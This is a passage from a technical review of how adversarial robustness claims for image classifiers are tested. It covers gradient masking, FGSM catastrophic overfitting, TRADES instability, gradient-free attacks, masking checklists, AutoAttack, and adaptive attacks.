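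This would mean that the toy example exaggerates how strongly training favours a masked network. But Pan's training uses heavy label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes and the usual formula, a smoothing of 0.4 keeps the loss above 1.44, while guessing at random gives 2.30. If Pan measured the smoothed loss, it may not be flat, because a swing of 7.5% either way could cover about a third of the range between 1.44 and 2.30.

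*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so a network could learn to read the label from the perturbation. That would help explain why accuracy under FGSM doubled in the collapse. Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning a collapsed network to repair it, or discouraging unusually large deviations in the weights during training.

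### Remedies and where they stand

An early remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10 this only raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%.

They also found that the randomness hardly mattered. Starting at a random point and clipping the result to the budget shortens the average perturbation, to the equivalent of about 7/255 per pixel at a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

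One remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at a perturbation budget of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Adding attack steps does not always prevent the collapse, since training with two-step PGD also collapsed at large budgets. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes two other remedies: switching to PGD until the network recovers, and choosing a separate step size for each image.

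Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on a validation set drops more than 8 points below its best. The following robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. The figures for the other methods come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares methods of this kind under one protocol:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
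|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| Pan's method | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, and that checkpoint usually predates the collapse. Single-step training therefore now matches multi-step training on these benchmarks, in about half the training time.

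It is less clear that Pan's reset has solved the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the underlying method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% with the reset. On one run, raising the reset's threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final robust accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. In another collapsed run, validation accuracy under PGD stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared, and Pan knows of no validation measure that would have caught this.

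### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits for an image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$. Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training:

$$\lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2 .$$

This gives training another way to lower the loss by weakening the attack, because the penalty is small whenever the attack finds an image with nearly the same logits. The penalty also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing them all by 10 makes it 100 times smaller without changing any adversarial examples, although this raises the cross-entropy on images that the network classifies correctly.

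Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced this to 0.6% within the same budget in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their released code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, reduces accuracy to 0.1%, and 98.6% of its targeted attacks produce the chosen wrong class.

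Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found that, close to some of them, the loss surface was lower and bumpier than for an ordinary network. Bumps like these can trap a short attack before it reaches the higher losses further out, so the attack needs many more steps.

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that take less compute and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different clean images more alike, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach et al., 2018) found that both only make the attack's optimisation harder. Adversarial logit pairing did add some robustness when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

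### TRADES, on an unlucky seed

TRADES is still a standard method, but its loss resembles logit pairing:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original, and the constant β sets the weight given to this difference. The attack used in training alters the image to change the network's output, regardless of the correct label.

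Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the same code with the same settings sometimes produces a masked network, depending only on the random seed. These are accuracies for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, in per cent. Square is a black-box attack that searches at random and uses no gradients:

| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
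|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular seed | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable seed | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A developer who chose between these networks by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable one, which has about half the robust accuracy of the other.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, this many runs out of ten were unstable:

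| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A learning rate of 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6, so the finding is no reason to distrust every TRADES result. In the earlier comparison of loss functions, also on CIFAR-10, the TRADES model's accuracy was only about 2 points lower under AutoAttack than under cross-entropy PGD.

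In some epochs of an unstable TRADES run, the network classified the adversarial training images more accurately than the clean ones. A network that has collapsed during FGSM training can do this too, but FGSM uses one attack step and this run used ten. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is that the attack pushes the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images apart while training pulls them together. In the epoch when the instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

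### What FOSC measures

Li and colleagues detected the problem during training with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a measure from 2019. If an attack on $x$ ends at $x^k$, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \big\langle x' - x^k,\, \nabla_x \ell(x^k) \big\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\, \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\big\rangle .$$

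The second form ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget, assuming the loss is linear around $x^k$. For example, suppose an attack with a budget of 0.03 has raised two pixels by 0.03 each, and the gradient there is (4, −2). FOSC is then 0.03 × (4 + 2) − (0.03 × 4 − 0.03 × 2) = 0.12. Under the linear assumption, the attack would gain this amount by lowering the second pixel by 0.06, to the other end of its allowed range.

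A high FOSC means that the attack stopped too early or kept jumping across a rugged surface. A FOSC of zero means only that the attack cannot improve further by following the gradient. Toy network B has a FOSC of zero at $s = 0.21$, where PGD gets stuck, and so does any network whose gradient has underflowed. FOSC also grows with the scale of the gradient, so a threshold that suits one network may not suit another.

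Some unstable runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large change to the weights. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding Gaussian noise to the training images in the first ten batches after any epoch with a high FOSC. They also reject any checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as on regular seeds, and accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. Raising β to 6 at the same batch size also avoided the problem, but changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

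### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can be correct and far from zero, and still mislead an attack because it adds up two effects of very different size. The gradient of the margin loss is

$$\nabla_x\Big(\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y\Big) = \nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y ,$$

where $r$ is the strongest rival class. If one term is much larger at the start, the attack follows it and ignores the other, even if the smaller term leads to an adversarial example. Ma, Jiang and colleagues named this problem imbalanced gradients in a 2023 paper.

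Take a single pixel again, with $s$ as the fraction of the budget:

$$z_y = 2 - 0.5\tanh(6s), \qquad z_r = 1 - 2s .$$

At $s = 0$, raising the pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the rival logit at a rate of 2, so an attack using the margin loss raises it. But the correct logit soon levels off, and the attack stops at $s = 0.11$, where the rival logit is still 0.93 below the correct one. An attack that maximizes only the rival logit lowers the pixel instead. At $s = -1$ the rival logit is 3 and the correct logit is about 2.5, so the network gives the wrong answer.

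The margin decomposition attack uses this idea by following one term alone for the first part of the search, then switching to the full margin. It then repeats the search starting with the other term, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which term is misleading. In the example, starting with the correct logit leads to $s = 1$, and switching to the full margin then brings the attack back to 0.11.

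*Auto-ART* reports that this attack beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but it credits the attack to other researchers, so the figure needs checking against the original source. Random restarts can also help, and work well with one pixel, but with thousands of pixels the effects of a random start largely cancel out.

### Longer attacks or different attacks?

MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, loses much of its apparent lead under stronger attacks. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, used it as a baseline for their own method, HICAT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy in per cent was:

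| | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.25 | 55.45 | 52.26 | 50.67 |
| HICAT | 61.87 | 61.11 | 56.59 | 54.56 |

Luo and colleagues write that MART degrades sharply as attacks lengthen from 10 to 500 steps, and that HICAT's stability suggests it isn't merely obstructing the attack, but the table hardly supports this contrast. Both methods lost about 0.8 points when the attack went from 10 to 50 steps. Switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered MART's score by another 4.8 points and HICAT's by 6.6. HICAT is still more robust than MART, but its PGD figure is more inflated.

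Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) reports that MART had higher accuracy than TRADES under 40-step PGD with five restarts (52.7% to 51.7%), but lower accuracy with the margin loss (48.8% to 49.9%) and under AutoAttack (47.2% to 48.8%).

To check whether their training method masked gradients, Mahdi and colleagues lengthened PGD from 40 to 1,000 steps, which lowered accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%. But their main model trained with this method scored 49.79% under AutoAttack, so PGD on cross-entropy probably overstated accuracy by more than 2 percentage points even at 1,000 steps.

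### Which adversarially trained models have kept their figures

Models trained with several steps of PGD against the correct label have held up best. In their 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for one such model. By 2020, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, researchers had formally verified small networks trained this way, and nobody had broken the larger ones in public challenges. A re-evaluation with AutoAttack that year ranked standard PGD training above most newer defences, many of which were less robust than reported.

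A likely reason is that a multi-step attack is harder to mislead. PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so a loss surface that misleads FGSM once has to mislead PGD repeatedly. In Mahdi and colleagues' tests, accuracy after standard PGD training was only 2.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 5.5 points for MART. TRADES has held up nearly as well at the usual settings, with a drop of 2.9 points.

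Later models have reached higher robust accuracy mainly through larger networks and more training data. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, a large network trained with 100 million generated images kept 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

Pan also checked which images each model still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Models trained by different methods largely agreed on which images were hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. For collapsed models the correlation was only 0.39. One would expect separately trained models to agree if some images really are harder to defend, but not if each network had made the attack fail in its own way.

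## Which warning signs reveal gradient masking, and how often do they mislead?

Researchers could recognise the unstable TRADES networks because the gradient-free Square attack broke more images than PGD did. An attacker with the gradients can always ignore them and run Square, so PGD should break at least as many images unless something is wrong with the gradients. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 review lists five warning signs, most of which compare attacks in this way.

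### Five results that should not happen

PGD can correct its direction after every step, so a one-step attack such as FGSM should not beat it. If it does, PGD has probably got stuck. A black-box attacker knows less than a white-box attacker, so it should not do better. An attack with no limit on its budget can turn any image into any other, so it should always succeed. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points per image, should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. A larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, so it should help the attacker.

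| Warning sign | Failure it detects | What it misses | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack beats iterative attack | iterative search stuck, or its steps too small | masking that defeats both attacks | one gradient |
| Black-box attack beats white-box attack | missing or misleading gradients | adversarial examples that neither attack finds | thousands of runs or more, or an attack on another model |
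| Unbounded attack does not always succeed | an attack that fails when success is certain | masking that only slows the attack | one more attack |
| Random sampling finds examples that gradients miss | an attack that overlooks large regions of errors | nearly all adversarial examples in large images | 100,000 runs |
| Larger budget does not help | an attack that is blocked or stuck | accuracy that falls, but too slowly | one attack per budget |

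If one of these signs appears, the attack has failed somewhere, as it did with the ballot readers, whose accuracy rose with the budget. An attack can also fail without producing any of these signs. Toy network B in the previous section misclassifies some images within the budget, but FGSM and PGD both miss them. PGD, the iterative attack, still looks stronger than FGSM, as expected, because it lowers the margin slightly while FGSM raises it.

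Random sampling is a particularly weak test. Suppose the margin is a linear function that depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and let one unit be the effect of moving one value by the full budget. The worst change shifts the margin by 3,072 units. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their effect has a standard deviation of only 32 units. The most harmful of 100,000 random points will typically reach about 140 units, less than 5% of the maximum. At a budget of 8/255, random sampling would therefore succeed only on images that the worst change could break at a budget of about 0.4/255.

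### Attacks that use no gradients

Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992, into an attack. At each step, SPSA adds a small random change to the whole image, subtracts the same change from the original, and compares the model's two outputs. It repeats this for $n$ pairs and averages the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{f(x+\delta v_j) - f(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\; v_j .$$

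Here $f$ is the margin, δ is the size of the change, and each $v_j$ contains a random +1 or −1 for every pixel value. The attack then takes a step along $\hat g$ and clips the image to the budget. It uses the finite-difference check described earlier to guide its steps. Because δ is not infinitesimal, the estimate can also be more useful than the exact gradient where the loss is rugged.

The drawback is noise. If $f$ is linear with slopes $w_i$, the estimate for pixel $i$ is $w_i$ plus a random contribution from every other pixel. With $d$ slopes of equal size, the standard deviation of this noise is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the slope:

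| Image | Pairs per step | Noise relative to slope | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 16 | 7.0 | 56% |
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 32 | 4.9 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 13.9 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 0.6 | 95% |

Real slopes vary in size, and SPSA estimates the large ones more reliably. Even so, a strong attack takes a lot of computation. With 8,192 pairs and 40 steps, it runs the network 655,360 times per image.

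SPSA needs no derivative, so it can directly attack a defence that includes a rounding or compression step. On ImageNet images protected by JPEG compression, adversarial examples made on the undefended network reduced accuracy to 15% at a budget of 2/255. Uesato and colleagues reduced it to 0% by attacking the whole defence with SPSA.

Square Attack searches for adversarial examples at random, without estimating a gradient. It changes the pixels in a randomly chosen square by the maximum allowed amount and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. It typically needs to run the model a few thousand times per image. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, flags a result as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues warn that this flag will miss some flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial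 examples is harder without gradients.

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted class. They usually start from an image that the model misclassifies and move it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A saturated softmax does not affect them, because extreme probabilities do not change the predicted class. But each prediction gives little information, so these attacks often need to run the model tens of thousands of times, and a randomised defence makes them even slower.

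### Why a failed black-box attack is weak evidence

A black-box attack can fail because it is a poor attack, even when the model has no robustness. The high-level guided denoiser, which cleans images with a neural network before classifying them, won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks made without knowledge of the defence. In Uesato and colleagues' replication, adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier at 2/255 barely lowered the defended model's ImageNet accuracy, leaving it at 75%. The denoiser is differentiable, so they then ran ordinary PGD through the whole model, and accuracy fell to 0%.

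*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) nevertheless takes high accuracy on transferred examples as a sign that its defence doesn't mask gradients. The defence's accuracy on them was between 82% and 92%, higher than under white-box attack. This shows that the transferred examples weren't more effective than the white-box attack, but the guided denoiser would have given the same result whether or not its gradients were masked.

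A black-box attack can have the same flaw as the white-box attack. SPSA uses finite differences, so underflow in the cross-entropy loss and rounded pixels can distort its results, just as they can distort the results of the finite-difference check.

Comparing only average accuracies can also hide masking. Suppose a model classifies every clean image correctly, PGD leaves 50% accuracy and SPSA leaves 60%. PGD, the white-box attack, is stronger, as expected. But if the two attacks break different images, running both could leave as little as 10% accuracy.

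The remedy is to compare the attacks image by image. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran a compute-intensive version of SPSA, with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 steps, on a network trained partly on unlabelled images. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and a plot of the final margins showed few images on which SPSA had done better. These comparisons are much better grounds for trusting PGD than a failed transfer attack, although SPSA and PGD could still miss the same adversarial examples.

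### A masked network that passes all five tests

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers soon used them as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and presents a counterexample from one of them.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), a defence from 2019 that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations. The network learns how much noise to add during adversarial training. PNI's developers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. For the noisy networks, they also ran PGD with EOT, which averaged the gradient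 over 25 runs at each step. These are accuracies at 4/255, in per cent:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 61.7 | 50.9 | – |
| Noise in weights, one scale per layer | 71.2 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| Noise in weights, one scale per channel | 72.7 | 60.4 | 42.6 |
| Noise in weights, one scale per weight | 72.4 | 63.4 | 48.0 |
| Noise in activations, one scale per layer | 67.3 | 55.1 | 42.6 |

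The noise seems to add 4 to 12 points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but under EOT every noisy network does worse than the one without noise. The same happened in all 16 comparisons, which included a second budget and a vision transformer.

PNI passes because its noise weakens PGD without stopping it. Spurious robustness of 12 to 18 points is large enough to reverse the paper's conclusion, but too small to make FGSM beat PGD or stop an unbounded attack from succeeding. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* similarly criticises such checklists because they mostly give yes-or-no answers and ignore the degree of masking.

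The counterexample has two weak points. Popovic and colleagues relied on the PNI paper for most of the five results and didn't repeat all five on their own networks. Their evidence that the gain was spurious is also stronger than their evidence that the noise did harm, because the EOT attack used 250 gradients per restart, while the network without noise faced only 10. A longer attack might have lowered that network's accuracy too.

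They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but accept that the checklist would still not cover every case. Their comparison with the same network without the defence is at least as useful, because it measures what the defence adds under the best available attack.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look for faults inside the attack as it runs, instead of comparing final accuracies. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

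| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | the attack returns a harmless image after finding an adversarial one | keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last 10 steps | more steps or larger ones |
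| Transfer failure | the image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | an attack with no budget fails | change the loss |

To save time, the checks for unavailable gradients, unstable predictions and unconstrained failure use only ten images, and one positive result is enough to flag a problem. Ten can be too few. For one ballot-reading model, the gradient was zero on 17.9% of images, so a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 14% of the time.

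The 10% threshold is based on nine models. The average variation in the loss was at least 0.41 for the two models with unstable gradients and at most 0.03 for the other seven, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. But the distance of 0.001 is for the whole image, or about 0.00002 per pixel on CIFAR-10, so the staircase function described earlier, with its first jump at 0.005, would look stable.

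Pintor and colleagues then tested seven defences on 100 images each. The first accuracy column is for the original attack, the second for the better of two APGD attacks (one with cross-entropy and one with DLR), and the third for the repaired attack, all in per cent:

| Defence | Indicators that fired for the original attack | Original | APGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95 | 0 | 1 |
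| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector that checks how stable an answer is | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77 | 3 | 1 |
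| JPEG compression with a layer that misleads gradients | transfer failure | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection, another detector | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75 | 2 | 3 |

For four of the seven defences, running APGD with two losses would have worked about as well as the repairs. The indicators helped most with k-winners-take-all, the random transformations and JPEG compression, which kept between 12% and 51% accuracy under a standard attack. They also helped narrow down which repair to try, although designing a new loss or attacking a whole defence still requires human judgement.

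Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had already broken them, so the results don't measure how often the indicators would catch an unknown fault. They had only two sound evaluations for comparison, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, and no indicator fired for either.

Six further models from leading conferences gave a less clear result. Unconstrained attacks failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth, which had 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack can fail far from the original image and still work well close to it, so the failure of an unconstrained attack doesn't mean that the robust accuracy at 8/255 is badly wrong.

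One of the six models, trained with MMA, had 47% accuracy under APGD but 39.8% under AutoAttack in the earlier comparison of loss functions, so the 47% figure was probably too high. Yet this model had the fewest unconstrained failures of the six, two out of ten, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how much robustness is spurious.

### SPSA on kernel classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with kernel classifiers, which label an image by its similarity to the training images. It found the kernel classifiers more robust in most cases and used SPSA, a gradient-free attack, to check for gradient masking.

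SPSA exposed one type. Random-feature classifiers approximate a kernel by combining many random waves, and those that approximate the Laplacian kernel looked extremely robust to PGD. These are accuracies for such a classifier with 50,000 features on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters:

| Budget | PGD (%) | SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1/255 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
| 4/255 | 85.8 | 56.3 |
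| 8/255 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 81.1 | 8.6 |
| 55/255 | 59.4 | 8.0 |

At 8/255, at least 54 percentage points of the accuracy under PGD were spurious. PGD always did better with a larger budget, so checking only for that would have raised little suspicion.

Yadav and colleagues blame the distribution from which the Laplacian version draws its frequencies, which often produces extremely large values. A wave's height is limited but its slope grows with its frequency, so a few very high-frequency waves can dominate the gradient while hardly affecting the classifier's output. SPSA measures the change over a finite distance, which limits how much a high-frequency wave can contribute. With the smoother Gaussian kernel, extreme frequencies are rarer, and PGD was stronger than SPSA.

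Yadav and colleagues are too confident in taking SPSA's lower success rate on the remaining models as confirmation that there is no masking. They used only 16 or 32 samples per step, which by the calculation above gives the right sign for about 56% to 58% of pixels. On a support vector machine with the Laplacian kernel, SPSA left 69.2% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, while PGD left 11.4%. Since SPSA missed so many adversarial examples on a model where PGD works, it could easily miss them on a model where PGD fails. Both attacks also used cross-entropy, so any fault in that loss would affect both.

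### What is a clean checklist worth?

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the opposites of these warning signs as properties that indicate sound gradients. Recent papers on defences often use the same reasoning, as Mahdi and colleagues did with their 1,000-step PGD test.

Jiang and colleagues likewise report no signs of masking for their spiking-network defence. Their figures for networks without adversarial training can be used in a more demanding test, which asks how far the defence stays ahead of its best rival as the attack improves:

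| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier defence | 31.7 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.6 | 20.6 | 34.5 | 9.0 |
| Lead | 15.9 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 |

PGD beats FGSM in every case, so the defence passes the checklist. On CIFAR-100, however, it loses nearly all of its lead under the stronger attack.

The chance that a defence is masked despite passing the checklist depends on how common masking is and how many masked defences pass. In the 2018 review, seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Suppose a new defence comes from a similar group, and that all sound defences and half of the masked ones pass the checklist. A defence that passes would still have a 64% chance of being masked. To bring that below 10%, the checklist would have to catch about 97% of masked defences. Masking may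 be less common now than in 2018. The PNI counterexample shows that some masked defences pass, but one example is not enough to estimate how many.

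## Are standard attack suites enough, or must each defence get its own attack?

A weak defence can pass every warning-sign test, so an evaluator also needs an attack strong enough to break it. Evaluators can run the same suite of attacks on every model, which makes the results comparable, or design an adaptive attack for each defence using full knowledge of how it works. Researchers have adopted a fixed suite as the minimum test, but adaptive attacks keep exposing weaknesses that the suite misses.

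### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness figures to researchers running PGD with a fixed step size, maximising cross-entropy, and rarely trying any other kind of attack. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and fixes every setting in advance, so it needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

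| Attack | How it searches | Failure it should cover | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | badly chosen step size | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | the same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | cross-entropy gradients that vanish or mislead | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | a search that gets stuck maximising a loss | 900 steps |
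| Square Attack | changes random squares, without gradients | missing or misleading gradients | 5,000 runs |

On CIFAR-10, nine target classes cover every wrong answer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they cover fewer than 1% of them.

APGD starts with steps of twice the budget, which lets it cross the whole allowed range at once. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and goes back to the best image so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. On the narrow ridge described earlier, where a fixed step jumped back and forth forever, these checks would soon shorten the steps.

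The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. APGD lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with DLR. Croce and Hein found that the plain margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better. The later comparison of loss functions favoured the margin loss, so trying both is safer.

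### How far published figures fell, and what the leaderboard leaves out

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10 points lower. These larger drops are more telling, because four attacks together will usually break a few more images than a single attack. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

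In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for models that the standard version may not suit, according to the project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The checks warn the user if, for example, the model's output is random, its gradients are zero, or Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attacks missed.

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024, its leading CIFAR-10 entries had between 73% and 76% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, and all of them were built on adversarially trained networks. RobustBench accepts only models that have mostly non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude Defense-GAN, diffusion purifiers and every randomised defence, which are the defences a fixed suite is most likely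 to fail on. The maintainers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on entries where AutoAttack has raised a warning.

Adversarial training changes only the weights, so the finished model is an ordinary network, and standard attacks are usually adequate for testing it. But it is easy to build a useless test-time defence that raises the AutoAttack score. Suppose a network keeps 50% accuracy under the full suite and 58% under Square Attack alone. If the developer adds a fine rounding step before the network, the three gradient attacks receive a gradient of zero and fail, leaving only Square Attack effective. Accuracy under the suite rises to about 58%, so the rounding seems to have added 8 points of robustness.

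Randomness can weaken Square Attack as well. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that mask their gradients despite being fully differentiable. Randomised ensembles of these networks came close to the best published accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Thirteen defences and thirteen attacks

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of researchers testing their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already faced some kind of adaptive attack, and their new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Twelve of the teams behind these defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

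None of these attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues think that earlier papers on breaking defences misled designers by showing only the final attack and leaving out the failed attempts. Designers then copied an attack that had broken another defence without adapting it to their own.

Their own method starts with a list of guesses about why the original evaluation might have failed, drawn first from the paper and then from the code. They write a loss that should make the attack succeed if a guess is right, and run something close to plain gradient descent on it. If the attack fails, they examine how, revise the guess and try again. They add complexity only when a simpler attack has failed, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose. They broke the error-correcting-codes defence described earlier in this way, first by repairing its unstable arithmetic and then by searching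 more thoroughly.

They sort the remedies into six themes:

| Remedy | Defences it applied to, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Find the one or two components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Change the objective, for example by aiming at a chosen class | 6 |
| Use a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger | 5 |
| Optimise the loss differently, with more steps or without gradients | 5 |
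| Use an equally strong attack when adding adversarial training | 3 |

No single remedy applied to more than seven of the thirteen defences, and eleven defences needed at least two remedies. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Changing the objective was especially useful against defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and alters the input until the network's internal activations match that image's. The detector then receives normal-looking activations, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

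### A worked case: k-winners-take-all

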